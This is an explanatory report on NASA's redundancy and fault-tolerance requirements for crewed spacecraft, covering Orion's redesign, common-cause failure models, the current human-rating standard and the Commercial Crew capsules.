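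Suppose, for example, that a system has two strings, each with one sensor and one computer. Without cross-strapping, the system stops working if each string loses a part, which happens in four of the six possible pairs of failures. With cross-strapping, a sensor from one string can feed the computer in the other, so the system stops working only if both sensors or both computers fail, which is two of the six pairs. The system is still only one-fault tolerant because it cannot survive every pair. The added connections can also let a fault spread from one string to the other.

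Hatfield said that in most cases the teams didn't need a complete second backup, because a simpler and lighter device could do the job in an emergency. The project also worked on a way for the crew to return after losing active cooling or computer control. For re-entry, the designers planned a series of fallback modes, from the primary guidance system down to manual control and finally an unsteered ballistic descent. Apollo had taken a similar approach, with backups that often did less than the equipment they replaced.

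Bergin's *Overweight Orion may result in landing solution* reports from program documents that Orion was overweight again by April 2008, despite the redesign. NASA's Administrator, Mike Griffin, thought Orion's avionics were not modern enough, wasted mass and power, and required too much cooling. The project had also made water landings the standard plan, partly because landing on the ground required more mass. Redundancy was therefore only one of the things that Orion's designers gave up or reconsidered to save weight.

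### Backup flight software

NASA relaxed its requirement for backup flight software in much the same way as its rule on equipment failures. The 2003 edition generalized the Shuttle's solution by requiring independently developed software in phases such as ascent and entry. Revision A allowed the alternatives that the Orbital Space Plane program had proposed. Revision B required only some means of limiting dangerous software behavior, so each program could decide whether it needed a backup.

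Constellation compared many defenses against a software error that would disable all the primary computers. Engineers could try to prevent or remove errors through reviews, analysis and testing. They could build checks into a single program so that it would detect an unreasonable result or return to an earlier saved state. Or they could write several versions of the program and compare their results.

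The Ares I team decided against backup software. It judged the risk low given the short flight, the size and complexity of the code, and the techniques used to write it. The team estimated the cost of a backup at 20 to 40 percent of the primary software load. It considered its existing coding techniques sufficient to meet the intent of the rule.

The Orion team reached the opposite conclusion and wanted a backup with different software running on different hardware. This went further than the Shuttle, whose fifth computer was the same type as the other four. The backup would cover periods when the crew could not wait for the primary system to recover. These included launch, the return from orbit through landing, and certain operations in space, such as firing the engine to leave the Moon or backing away from a docking attempt.

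Orion's backup only had to get the crew through the crisis, on the assumption that the primary software could then be recovered, so it did not need all of the primary software's functions. The team also planned manual controls that would let the crew breathe, communicate and manage critical electrical loads without computers or the data network. During an emergency entry, the crew would be able to control the capsule's roll and fire its explosive devices by hand.

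Dropping the fixed requirement let NASA match the backup to the vehicle, as these decisions show. A rocket that flies for minutes does not necessarily need the same backup as a spacecraft that travels to the Moon. But the Ares I decision relied heavily on confidence in the quality of the rocket's code, and *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* contains no estimate of how often such an error in the code would occur. The 2003 rule would have protected the crew even if the code was worse than NASA believed.

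### Better use of mass, or a lower standard?

When asked whether the changes would make Orion less safe, Hatfield answered "absolutely not" and said the project was keeping the same overall safety targets. On this view, the old rule made designers use mass for backups that added little safety, and the new approach let them use it where the risk was greatest.

*Orion Systems Engineering Lessons Learned* (Do, 2009), a set of student slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes mass as a currency for buying fault tolerance. The slides call the result a "single fault tolerant system which is better than a two fault (tolerant) design", but they give no figures for this, so it is weak evidence. They also credit stripping down the vehicle with revealing many safety-critical areas that the written requirements had not explicitly covered.

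The less favorable view is that NASA changed its standard because Orion could not meet it, and the timing lends this some support. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* presents the weight-reduction exercise as an implementation of Revision B, but the Inspector General's audit puts the start of the redesign in June 2007, when Revision A was still in force. Revision A permitted exceptions, so the designers did not necessarily break the rule by starting from one-fault tolerance. Still, the 2008 rule formalized a method that NASA's engineers had already adopted under pressure to save weight.

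The two views are compatible, because a change made to save weight can also make sense for safety. Weight itself affects safety, since backups are no help if they make a vehicle too heavy to reach orbit, and a heavy backup can displace something more useful.

Hatfield's assurance is less conclusive than it sounds, because a one-fault design could meet the original risk target and still be more dangerous than a two-fault design that was safer than the target required. He might answer that the two-fault design was too heavy to fly, so the one-fault design should be compared with other designs that the Ares I could lift. But NASA had also chosen the Ares I, and a more powerful rocket could have carried more backups, though with its own costs and risks.

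The case for the new approach also depends on the quality of the analysis, and Orion's redesign did not get all the scrutiny that NASA's procedures called for. From July to August 2007, the project held a major design review of the old, overweight configuration while a separate group worked on its replacement. The review board declared the review successful, although it noted in its minutes that the design missed its mass requirements. Lockheed Martin received an award fee of $41.4 million, partly because the review took place by the end of August.

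The NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that much of the redesigned vehicle "did not receive the benefit of a Phase A life-cycle review", the formal check at that stage of development. It criticized the review process, not the lower fault tolerance. NASA's Chief Engineer disagreed with a recommendation to tighten the entry criteria for such reviews, arguing that designers were still comparing options at that stage. The auditors accepted that experts eventually examined the new configuration outside the formal review.

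An independent board also examined the new configuration, after a briefing in December 2007. It recommended that the project proceed, but its January 2008 report listed significant technical issues to resolve before the next major review. These included threats to the mass margin and the need for an adequate definition of loss of crew and loss of mission. The need for a better definition casts some doubt on the claim that the project was putting redundancy where it would most reduce risk, because the designers had already completed two rounds of buy-backs when the board raised the issue.

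Constellation's experience with testing suggests another danger. *First Crewed Flight* (Noriega, Arceneaux and colleagues, 2011), which draws on its writers' work in the program office, argues that NASA's human-rating requirements were not specific enough to defend a test plan against budget cuts. The program had to reduce its testing plans at least once a year. Because the requirements left managers to decide which tests were necessary, it was easy to classify some necessary work as less than critical and then cut it. The paper suggests agreeing on an "incompressible" list of tests early in a program, but acknowledges that a list based on judgment would offer only limited protection.

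When only a judgment about risk requires a second backup, that backup is vulnerable in much the same way as the tests they were writing about. The one-fault minimum in Revision B is firmer, since a program can't remove the first backup just because its analysts consider the primary system reliable.

Orion outlasted Constellation and first carried astronauts in 2026, on Artemis II. That one flight can't show whether the redesign made the spacecraft safer, because a vehicle that loses its crew once in 100 missions and one that does so once in 1,000 would both very likely complete a single flight safely.

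## When does another backup stop adding safety?

Another copy of a unit stops adding much safety when the copies are more likely to fail from one shared cause than to fail separately. With reliable equipment, this can happen after the first backup. That would explain why, in the launch records that Constellation's engineers cited, a first backup helped a lot and a second helped very little. With equipment that fails often, a second or even a third backup can still add enough safety to justify its weight.

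### Units in parallel and in series

Let Q be the probability that a unit fails during a mission, so its reliability is 1 − Q. Units are in parallel if any one of them can do the job. If failures are independent, a set of n identical units in parallel fails with probability Qⁿ. Units are in series if all of them have to work, which happens with probability (1 − Q)ⁿ and becomes less likely as n grows. A hundred units in series, each 99.9 percent reliable, will all work on only about 90 percent of missions.

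Most systems combine the two arrangements, and their reliability depends on where the designer puts the copies. Jones's *Design for Reliability (DfR) in Space Life Support* compares duplicating a whole system with duplicating each of its parts. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10 chance of failing and consists of ten equally reliable parts in series. With a complete second system, both fail about once in 100 missions. If each part has its own backup instead, a given pair fails about once in 10,000 missions, so one of the ten pairs fails about once in 1,000. Both designs use the same amount of spare hardware and are one-fault tolerant, but the second fails a tenth as often. Orion's cross-strapping relied on the same principle.

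### Adding shared causes

The formula Qⁿ is too optimistic because it ignores common-cause failure. The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which *Common Cause Failure Modeling* (Stott, Britton and colleagues) traces to Fleming's work in 1975. Besides the failure probability, the model needs only β, the share of a unit's failures that strike all its copies at once. The remaining failures affect one unit at a time.

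All n units fail if a shared cause occurs, or if each unit happens to fail for a reason of its own. The probability is therefore

((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ

The sum is approximate because it counts twice the rare cases in which both things happen. Adding copies shrinks the first term but not the second, βQ, which does not depend on n. The total therefore stays above βQ however many copies the designer adds. The formula could also describe safeguard layers around an AI system if someone could estimate Q and β for them.

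Anderson and colleagues apply the model to their valve, which opens 95 times in 100, using a β of 3.09 percent. Two valves in parallel have a reliability of 0.9975 if failures are independent and 0.9961 if shared causes are included. They stop at two valves, but the same formula works for three and four. The last column below uses a β of 10 percent, which *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* gives as a typical share.

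| Valves in parallel | Chance that none opens, independent failures | With β = 3.09% | With β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0039 | 0.0070 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0017 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.0016 | 0.0050 |

With a β of 3.09 percent, the third valve makes the system about 2.3 times safer, compared with 20 times if failures were independent. The fourth valve removes only about 7 percent of the remaining risk.

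The third valve is still useful in this example because a valve that sticks once in 20 attempts is very unreliable. If each valve stuck once in 1,000 attempts, with the same β, two valves would both stick about 32 times in a million, and three would all stick about 31 times in a million. As a rough guide, once Q is smaller than β, shared causes account for more than half of a pair's risk, so no number of extra copies can halve it.

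*Redundancy*, by Jones, covers the opposite case, in which a single unit is too unreliable to last the mission. If each unit has a 50 percent chance of failing and β is 3 percent, the chance that every unit fails is about 25 percent with two units, 13 percent with three, 7 percent with four and 4 percent with five. A rule of stopping at one backup would be a poor guide for units this unreliable.

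### Shared causes that spare some copies

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy, but a real one may disable only some. Ma reports in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk analysts for American nuclear plants now mostly use two more detailed models. One of these, the alpha-factor model, gives separate probabilities for the failure of two copies, three copies and so on.

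*How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?* (Harden, 2017) estimates how often all the communication lines between a spacecraft's computer and a remote terminal would fail. It uses an illustrative failure rate and takes the shares of common-cause failures from nuclear plant data. In those data, 6.9 percent of failures affect both units of a pair, but only 4.1 percent affect all three units of a group of three and 0.4 percent affect all eight of a group of eight. The estimated risk of losing every line therefore keeps falling as lines are added, with no fixed floor. It is one in 1,000 missions with one line, one in 14,300 with two, one in 24,300 with three and one in 233,200 with eight.

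Harden concludes that the second line brings most of the benefit, since it removes 93 percent of the risk of a single line while the third removes another 2.9 percent. But the third line removes 41 percent of the risk that remains with two lines, so it is more useful than the comparison with a single line suggests.

Whether 41 percent matters depends on how often the rest of the vehicle fails. The third line prevents about one failure per 35,000 missions. On a rocket that fails once in 500 flights for other reasons, it would barely change the total risk, and the same mass might improve safety more if used elsewhere.

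### The Ares I avionics

NASA's engineers used this kind of comparison to decide how much redundancy the Ares I avionics needed. In September 2006 they assumed that failures in the rest of the rocket would cause the loss of one mission in 500, and calculated how the total risk changed as the avionics became more reliable. Avionics that failed once in 1,000 missions would raise the total to about one loss in 333. With a reliability of 0.99995, or one failure in 20,000 missions, the total would be about one in 488. Even perfect avionics would only improve that to one in 500, so the engineers chose 0.99995 as their goal.

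A second study, done before the upper stage's preliminary design review, compared actual one-fault-tolerant and two-fault-tolerant designs. It used beta factors from the Shuttle and deliberately pessimistic mission times from the Space Station. According to Anderson and colleagues, going beyond one-fault tolerance improved reliability negligibly in every redundancy scheme the engineers tried, because common-cause failures limited how reliable the system could be.

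The result depended heavily on β, the share of failures with a common cause. At 10 percent, the one-fault design would lose about one mission in 7,200. At 2.5 percent, the figure for electronics in the Shuttle's risk assessment, it would lose about one in 15,000, but the Shuttle had needed decades of development to get β that low. Reaching the goal of one in 20,000 would have required a β of about 1 percent, which Anderson and colleagues thought might be impossible.

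So NASA's chosen design probably missed its engineers' goal. Constellation's safety board approved the change to one-fault tolerance anyway, and the arithmetic supports that decision. With a β of 10 percent, the whole rocket would lose about one mission in 468, compared with one in 488 if the avionics met the goal. A fourth string would hardly have reduced the difference, because it would have shared most of the same causes of failure. These figures are for loss of the mission, which the crew might survive by aborting.

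The argument is weaker if the engineers of every subsystem use it. One subsystem that fails once in 7,200 missions hardly changes a total risk of one in 500, but ten of them would raise it to about one in 295. Someone has to add up the risks for the whole vehicle before each team decides its own share is negligible.

An early cost analysis for the Shuttle, *The Determination of Avionics Redundancy for Minimum Cost*, had reached nearly the same answer by a different method. It weighed the cost of each extra unit, including purchase, maintenance, weight and electric power, against the vehicles and missions the unit would save. Three copies were the most cost-effective for nearly all the equipment, but the Orbiter's central computer and inertial platform each justified a fourth.

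### When the more reliable design tolerates fewer faults

Replacing the eight solenoid valves on the Ares I with a single valve would have reduced the estimated risk but removed the backup, so the engineers looked at two more designs.

The other two designs both tolerated more failures than the single valve. One was the most reliable of the four, although it could not tolerate any one failure as the original eight valves could. The other was the least reliable. The original eight ranked first for fault tolerance and third for reliability.

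Anderson and colleagues use the case to argue for flexibility in the rule. The case supports them, since a strict one-fault rule would exclude the most reliable design. But that design was also more fault tolerant than the single valve, so the engineers found it by looking for redundancy as well as lower estimated risk. Without the rule, they might have accepted the single valve.

### Choosing which unit to trust

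The crew can command both of two parallel valves to open without knowing which one works. Many other backups take over only after a device detects that the primary unit has failed, and that device can fail too.

*Rechtin on Ultraquality*, which reproduces a passage by the systems engineer Rechtin, gives an example with two units that each fail once in 100 missions. Both fail once in 10,000 missions. If the switch that chooses between them also fails once in 100 missions, the arrangement fails slightly more often than a single unit would. This assumes that a broken switch ends the mission even when both units work. If the switch matters only after the first unit has failed, the arrangement fails about once in 5,000 missions, 50 times less often than a single unit. The designer therefore needs to know both how often the switch fails and what happens when it does.

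*Redundancy Switching Analysis* (1995), a reliability guideline for spacecraft, reports numerous cases in which a supposedly redundant system did not switch to its backup when the primary failed. It says a rigorous search could have revealed these problems in time to change the design. It recommends checking that a failure in one unit cannot damage the other or interfere with the switch.

This search becomes harder as redundant systems multiply. Each of the Shuttle's four thruster groups, for example, depended on one of four avionics strings. The strings drew power from three main buses, so they could not each have their own. According to NASA's account of the avionics, the engineers' practice of examining one area at a time proved inadequate where redundancy cut across several subsystems in this way.

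Jones warns that automated redundancy adds sensors, controllers and programmed operations, and that engineers may not understand well enough how these fail. Some of these failures can disable every copy. Jones goes further than most NASA documents and argues that the agency's fault-tolerance requirements can increase risk while making people too optimistic about reliability. The switching failures show that this can happen, but not how often the harm exceeds the benefit.

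### Extra checks on a needed action

The four-valve arrangement also protects against accidental opening, but it is less likely than two parallel valves to let the fluid through when the crew needs it. Anderson and colleagues give it a reliability of 0.9905 without shared causes of failure and 0.9895 with them.

They do not estimate how often a valve would open by accident, and the choice between the designs depends on that rate. The comparison below assumes that accidental flow is as bad as no flow and that failures are independent. With two parallel valves, either one opening causes accidental flow, so the probability is about twice that of a single valve opening by accident. With four, both valves on the same branch have to open, which is far less likely. But the four-valve design adds 0.007 to the chance of no flow, so it is safer only if each valve opens by accident more than about once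 in 280 missions.

The two extra valves give no protection against a shared cause, such as a computer error that commands all four valves to open, but they can still block the flow when the crew needs it.

The additional valves also bring four times the mass of a single valve and need more inspection and maintenance. The Space Station program rejected a central fire-suppression system partly for these reasons, after engineers had put much time and effort into the design. Anderson and colleagues think the engineers should have considered options outside the rule at the start. Jones considers the portable extinguishers that replaced the system an example of improving reliability through simplification.

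### Better units instead of more units

When another copy would add little, a designer can still make each copy more reliable. This lowers both the floor and the chance of separate failures, as long as β stays the same. For example, two valves that each stick once in 40 attempts would both stick about 14 times in 10,000. Three of the original valves, which stick once in 20 attempts, would all stick about 17 times in 10,000. The better pair is safer and lighter, although it tolerates one fewer fault.

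Improving a unit may also cost far more than adding a copy. Jones cites a rule of thumb that halving a unit's failure probability costs as much as developing the unit did, and other published formulas show costs rising more steeply. Building two units is commonly estimated to cost only about one and a half times as much as building one. A program may therefore choose the copy if money is tight and its rocket can carry the extra mass, or the better unit if it has money but little spare mass.

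The other possibility is to reduce β. Anderson and colleagues suggest running duplicate cables along opposite sides of the vehicle, having different people inspect the redundant units, and designing the units either to respond differently to the same stress or to all withstand it. For the pair of valves that each stick once in 20 attempts, halving β would lower the risk from 0.0039 to 0.0032. With three valves, it would lower the risk from 0.0017 to 0.0009. Separation and diversity therefore reduce risk by a larger proportion in a system that already has several copies.

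### How large is β?

Estimates of β vary enough that they can change the answer. The 3.09 percent in the valve example is a generic figure from 2003, based on a database of failures at nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *CCF Parameter Estimates* now gives results for 2020, with separate starting estimates for particular types of component.

The share of spacecraft failures that have a common cause varies widely. Rutledge and Mosleh, cited by Jones, classed 11 percent of 473 anomalies on the Shuttle's first 40 flights after the Challenger accident as common-cause failures. On the Space Station, about half of the oxygen generator's problems between 2009 and 2014 came from design errors and other common causes. Jones attributes this high share to the difficulty of testing and redesigning a system whose only working unit was in orbit, and thinks good design and thorough testing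 can reduce the share to a few percent. If β were 50 percent, a second copy of the valve would only halve the risk, and a third would barely reduce it further.

These shares are not strictly comparable, because an anomaly doesn't necessarily disable a unit. But they make it hard to justify using a β of 3 percent for a new spacecraft just because that value fits the average nuclear plant.

Stott and colleagues found that the same nuclear records could produce different estimates of the rate of shared failures. Nuclear plants test redundant standby equipment either all at once or one unit at a time. Under the guidance for analysts, one-at-a-time testing counts as more opportunities for a shared failure, so the same number of failures gives a lower rate. Constellation let each part of the program choose the assumption that best matched its own tests. One design could therefore look safer than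 another only because its analysts had interpreted the nuclear data differently. Stott and colleagues recommended using the all-at-once assumption throughout, regardless of how the program ran its tests.

Hark, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a separate work with a similar title, advise designers to consider a range of values for both independent and common-cause failures. This is sensible, and it means some decisions about a second backup will have no clear answer.

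### What the model leaves out

The beta-factor formula covers only the causes of failure that its data represent. *Design for Validation*, a paper on life-critical computer systems, divides the proof of safety into two tasks: calculating the probability that physical failures will defeat the system, and establishing that the system contains no design errors. The formula helps with the first task. An undiscovered design error has no failure record, so analysts cannot look up its probability in a database.

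Every Ares I flight computer was to carry the same software, and the team had decided against a backup program, so a fourth computer with another copy would not have helped against a programming error. A beta factor from the Shuttle's electronics would not necessarily show how likely such an error was.

The value of Q may be wrong too. Analysts often add up the failure rates of a system's components, which leaves out failures that arise when the components work together. Jones reports that the Station's life-support subsystems usually failed about ten times as often as predicted.

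Underestimating Q can make a second backup look less useful than it is. Suppose analysts expect a valve to stick once in 200 attempts, with a β of 3.09 percent. They will calculate that a third valve removes only 13 percent of the risk remaining with two, and they may leave it out to save mass. If the valve really sticks once in 20 attempts, the third would have removed 57 percent of that risk.

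## What does the current human-rating rule require?

NASA requires a crewed space system to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event. The program must analyze the whole system to show whether tolerating one failure is enough and what kind of backup the crew needs. This minimum is in NASA's technical standard for human-rating, NASA-STD-8719.29, which the agency approved in December 2023. The certification procedure is in a NASA directive, *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (NPR 8705.2C, 2017).

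NASA no longer allows technical requirements in its directives, so it moved the chapter containing the rule into a 2023 standard without changing any requirements. NASA's experts proposed many changes, but the agency deferred them to a future revision meant to fit its Moon to Mars plans and commercial partnerships.

In September 2026, NASA's overview of human-rating still listed the 2023 standard and NPR 8705.2C. The printed expiry date on NPR 8705.2C is 10 July 2025, but NASA still included it in its list of directives in May 2026, along with many others past their dates. The date alone therefore doesn't mean that NASA has withdrawn it.

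A third document, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), sets the rules for equipment for missions beyond low Earth orbit, such as crewed lunar landers and surface systems. However, Orion, its rocket and their ground systems remain under NPR 8705.2. The deep-space document has the same one-fault minimum but gives much more detail on the evidence a program needs when it cannot meet it.

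### Reference missions and certification

A program first defines its reference missions, the kinds of flight it wants certification for. For each mission, NASA expects the program to work through emergencies such as fire, collision, toxic air, loss of cabin pressure and illness, and to plan how the crew would survive them. Engineers also identify catastrophic hazards, the conditions that would lead to a catastrophic event if left uncontrolled.

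The certification applies only to those missions. A capsule certified for trips to a space station would need a new assessment before it carried people to the Moon, even if the capsule were unchanged.

For deep-space systems, Bayt lists 23 items of evidence that a program builds up over five reviews, from the first review of requirements to the last review before operations. These items include the main contributors to the risk of losing the crew, an analysis of human error, flight test results and every exception the program has requested. Before each mission, managers also check whether design changes or problems on the previous flight have undermined the certification.

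Throughout this process the program needs the agreement of the Technical Authorities, NASA officials for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine whose funding does not come from the program. Together, they and the program decide which failures the design must survive, how many, and whether a dissimilar backup is practical. The Technical Authorities can also impose further requirements on a particular vehicle. Their involvement is an important check on a program that is short of mass or money and so has an incentive to conclude that one backup is enough.

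### Justifying the redundancy

NASA applies the one-fault minimum to the system as a whole. A program can meet it with two identical units, a backup of a different design, cross-strapping between strings, or another system that can take over the job. The analysis has to cover how much mass and power each option requires and whether the added complexity would make the vehicle less safe overall.

NASA states in a note to the requirement that "redundancy alone does not meet the intent of this requirement". Its reason is that conditions nobody anticipated may disable identical backups together, which is called common-cause failure. A designer therefore has to show that the backup would survive whatever disabled the primary unit. NASA also wants performance to decline predictably, so there is time to notice a failure and recover.

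Hodson and colleagues describe a "disconcerting trend" of projects that present too little evidence because they have not worked out what the requirement means for their own avionics. Some designers reuse the approach from an uncrewed spacecraft without checking whether it controls the hazards to a crew. Others assume that failed equipment stops working, but it might switch something on at the wrong moment.

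The requirement is hard to interpret partly because it is one sentence long and, as Hodson and colleagues note, NASA's human-rating rules offer little guidance on avionics. Bayt makes each deep-space program write its own guidelines for interpreting the requirement and put them into its contracts, so suppliers know from the start what NASA will accept as fault tolerance.

### What counts toward the minimum

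Emergency equipment does not count toward the required fault tolerance. NASA reasons that such equipment limits the effects of a hazard after it has occurred and cannot be relied on to prevent the catastrophic event.

If a power supply could overheat and set fire to the material around it, a fire extinguisher would add nothing to the fault tolerance, because the fire might grow too large for the crew to put out with it. Two independent circuit breakers would add fault tolerance if either could cut the power before anything ignited, because one could fail and there would still be no fire.

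The rule is less clear about pressure suits, which may keep the crew alive if a hatch seal fails during re-entry and the cabin loses its air. NASA lists launch and entry suits among the emergency equipment that a program should not count toward fault tolerance, so the designer would need something like a second seal that can hold the pressure by itself. But in a note on the one-fault minimum, NASA also cites suits worn during re-entry as an example of dissimilar redundancy in existing vehicles. Both remarks are explanatory, and the binding sentence excludes "emergency equipment and systems" without mentioning suits. A program that wanted to count suits would have to settle the question with the Technical Authorities.

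A launch-abort system does not count toward the required fault tolerance either, because losing the rocket is a catastrophic event even if the crew escapes. Miller and colleagues had cited a launch escape system as a good example of a diverse backup, better for crew safety than another engine. NASA's current standard does require an abort capability from the launch pad to orbit, but in addition to the rocket's own fault tolerance.

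The abort system does lower the estimated risk to the crew. If a rocket failed once in 500 flights and the abort system saved the crew in nine failures out of ten, the crew would die about once in 5,000 flights. But the rocket's fault tolerance would not change, so the program could not use a good abort system to justify single points of failure in the rocket.

An early return to Earth can count as fault tolerance, provided the crew uses normal systems and procedures. Suppose a spacecraft in Earth orbit has only one cooling loop. If the loop fails, the cabin and electronics stay within safe limits for 12 hours, and the crew can land within six. The early return can serve as the backup, so the design tolerates the failure without a second loop. If the electronics overheated in three hours, the early return would not count. On a flight to the Moon, where the trip home takes days, the same spacecraft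 would need another way to stay cool. The number of faults a design tolerates therefore depends on the reference mission as well as the hardware.

### Hazards that redundancy cannot control

NASA exempts the main structure, the walls of pressure vessels and pressurized lines from the one-fault minimum. The program must instead control the risk of structural failure with approved standards and margins. Bayt gives the example of a safety factor of 1.4, which means the part can withstand 1.4 times the greatest load engineers expect it to carry.

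This is design for minimum risk, and strength is only part of it. NASA suggests measures at every stage of a part's life:

- Manufacturers can tell their workers which items are critical.
- Test engineers can age parts artificially, or run one unit well ahead of the rest of the fleet so that wear appears there first.
- Analysts can check their models against tests of the actual configuration and follow trends in failures.
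- Government inspectors can examine important features before work continues.

NASA takes a similar approach to radiation, electromagnetic interference, and impacts from meteoroids and debris. The Technical Authorities accept the method in advance, so a program does not need a separate waiver for each hazard of this kind.

Any other catastrophic hazard that fault tolerance cannot control needs a specific exemption. The Technical Authorities and the director of the Johnson Space Center must agree to it, and the director accepts the risk on the crew's behalf. According to Bayt, they would typically want the program to explain why it cannot provide a backup, how long the crew would be exposed to the hazard, and how quickly a failure would harm them. They would also want the part's test plan, flight record and contribution to the estimated risk of the mission.

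If a program made such a request today for the main engine of the Apollo service module, which had no backup for leaving lunar orbit, it could point to the engine's simple design and long series of ground tests. The exposure would also be short, since the engine had to run for only minutes. But a failure to ignite would leave the crew in lunar orbit, so the reviewers might ask for a design with a second engine, and an estimate of how much risk it would remove, before they accepted that a backup was impractical.

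A program may also argue that a part is reliable enough to fly without a backup, but Bayt then requires it to verify a numerical reliability target to a stated level of confidence, mainly with real test data. To show with 95 percent confidence that a part fails less than once in 100 uses, engineers need 299 independent tests without a failure. For less than once in 1,000 uses, they need 2,995. Few spacecraft parts are cheap enough to test that often, so adding a backup may sometimes be easier than proving that the crew can do without it. The expense also helps explain why Bayt suggests testing critical items until they break, to measure their margin and learn how a failure begins and spreads.

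### Software

The one-fault minimum applies to software as well as hardware, according to *HR-31*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook. The main danger, as on the Shuttle, is that one error could disable every computer running the same software. NASA calls this a software common-mode failure and gives three ways to deal with it.

NASA prefers a design that remains safe when all copies of the software fail. The vehicle might have a second program with different code, or manual controls that let the crew operate the equipment directly. These controls must bypass the faulty software, because otherwise one error can disable both the automatic system and its backup.

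NASA also treats a system without redundancy as fault tolerant if the software can recover from such a failure before the hazard takes effect. Suppose a computer needs 40 seconds to restart. A spacecraft coasting in orbit could probably drift that long without harm, so the restart would satisfy the rule there, but not in the last 40 seconds before a lunar landing. The program has to identify the periods when recovery would come too late, which NASA calls "blackout zones".

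If neither option is practical, the program can ask NASA to accept the risk. It has to make a case for each hazard, because NASA will not approve a general variance for the whole vehicle. The evidence should include strictly enforced coding standards, automated analysis of the code and an independent moderator for critical code reviews.

Careful development alone does not satisfy the rule. On the same handbook page, NASA does not recognize design for minimum risk as an acceptable control for these hazards, and accepts it only as grounds for approving a departure from the requirement. A likely reason NASA treats software more strictly than a tank is that software has no equivalent of a safety factor. Engineers can load a tank to 1.4 times its working pressure and see whether it holds, but no similar test shows how far a program is from failing.

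### Mistaken actions by operators

A crewed system must also tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophic event. NASA defines an operator as anyone who commands or works with the system during the mission, including ground controllers. The program uses a human error analysis to identify which inadvertent actions could cause a catastrophic event and to decide whether the design should tolerate more than one.

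The system must also tolerate an inadvertent human action after any single system failure. This makes the current rule stricter than "one-fault tolerant" suggests. If the analysis supports it, the rule may allow a design in which two equipment failures would cause a catastrophe, but it does not allow one in which an equipment failure followed by an inadvertent action would.

A valve that could vent the cabin's air into space might open only when the crew presses two separate switches, so one accidental press would not open it. But if the first switch had failed in the "on" position, an accidental press of the second would open the valve, so the design breaks the rule. A third switch in series would fix this. The design would then tolerate two accidental presses when all three switches work, and one after a switch has failed. NASA explicitly allows this reduction in protection after a failure.

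Like an extra valve in series, the third switch could also make it harder for the crew to vent the cabin quickly, for example to remove smoke. Bayt gives an order of preference that may help avoid such conflicts. Designers should first try to prevent the error, then make it less likely and easier to correct, and then limit its effects. For the valve, they might start by covering the switch or putting it in a better position.

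### A count, a calculation and proven practice

Besides the one-fault minimum, a system must meet limits on risk, such as a maximum loss-of-crew probability, "with a specified degree of certainty". Suppose the limit is 1 in 200 and NASA requires 90 percent certainty. A program whose best estimate is 1 in 250 would still fail if its analysts saw a 20 percent chance that the true risk was higher than 1 in 200.

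Bayt instead has deep-space programs compare their average estimates with the limit. An average can hide a lot of uncertainty. An average of 1 in 200 could mean that analysts are confident in that figure, or that they consider a risk of 1 in 100 and almost no risk equally likely. But Bayt requires programs to state the main uncertainties and test how much the result depends on key assumptions, so reviewers should be able to distinguish these cases.

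Under both documents, meeting the limit is not enough. NASA writes that calculated values are "not in themselves sufficient to determine that a system is safe", because they rest on assumptions and uncertain data. The program must also explain which controls it has chosen for each major risk, how well the crew's means of survival would work in an emergency, and why any dangerous phase of flight lacks a backup or an abort option.

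NASA's statements about redundancy and calculation closely follow the advice of Miller and colleagues, who wanted fault tolerance, a limit on the probability of failure and proven practices to be used together. They objected to using a fault count on its own. They also warned that a probability limit alone can produce unrealistic figures and false confidence, and that proven practices can miss something important that nobody has written down.

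The current standard keeps all three parts: a one-fault minimum, limits on risk, and approved standards and margins for components without a backup. Bayt repeats this combination almost word for word. The main change since the study by Miller and colleagues is that the minimum has dropped from two faults to one, so more of the crew's protection depends on the risk calculation and the quality of the engineering.

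The three parts can also fail together, because engineers can add a backup, estimate a probability or choose a test only for a hazard they have thought of. Miller and colleagues recall the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. Nobody had considered that a fire might start in the spacecraft during that test, and the astronaut Frank Borman told Congress that the cause was a "failure of imagination". NASA's standard addresses this danger through the reference missions. It calls for people to keep challenging the accident scenarios and the assumptions behind them, and treats this as essential to certification. But no count or calculation can show whether those people have thought of every hazard.

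## How was the rule applied to Commercial Crew?

NASA wrote its 2008 one-fault minimum into the requirements for SpaceX's Crew Dragon and Boeing's Starliner, the two capsules it chose to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It set stricter requirements for two parts of the flight. Near the Station, a capsule had to meet the Station's two-fault rule. During the return to Earth, the systems that steer the capsule had to tolerate either two failures or one failure with a backup of a different design.

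The companies analyzed their own designs against these rules, and NASA reviewed the results. Starliner's propulsion system lacked a backup it needed for two-fault tolerance when leaving orbit. Neither the company nor NASA noticed for years, until they were preparing for Starliner's first flight with astronauts in 2024.

### From human-rating to certification

In 2010, NASA's policy required human-rating only for vehicles it developed itself. For the commercial capsules, NASA (2010) drew up a separate certification based on its human-rating directive. It avoided the term "human-rating" because that might imply a capsule was fit to carry anyone, whereas the certification covered only flights with NASA's own astronauts or people it sponsored.

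The fault-tolerance clause is almost the same as the 2008 rule, including the exemption for structures and pressure vessels and the exclusion of emergency equipment.

In December 2011 the Commercial Crew Program issued a more detailed document, CCT-REQ-1130, which it revised several times. The edition in force from September 2017, NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017), includes the stricter rule for the return to Earth. The rule covers guidance, navigation and control of the flight path from the deorbit burn (the engine firing that takes a capsule out of orbit) to landing. Parachutes and aerodynamic control surfaces only have to meet the general one-fault minimum.

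Accepting one dissimilar backup in place of two-fault tolerance makes sense if failures with a shared cause are the main danger. Suppose a steering unit fails once in 1,000 flights and 10 percent of its failures would also disable identical copies. Three identical units would all fail together about once in 10,000 flights. Two units of different designs that share only 1 percent of their failures would both fail about once in 91,000 flights, although the pair tolerates one fewer fault.

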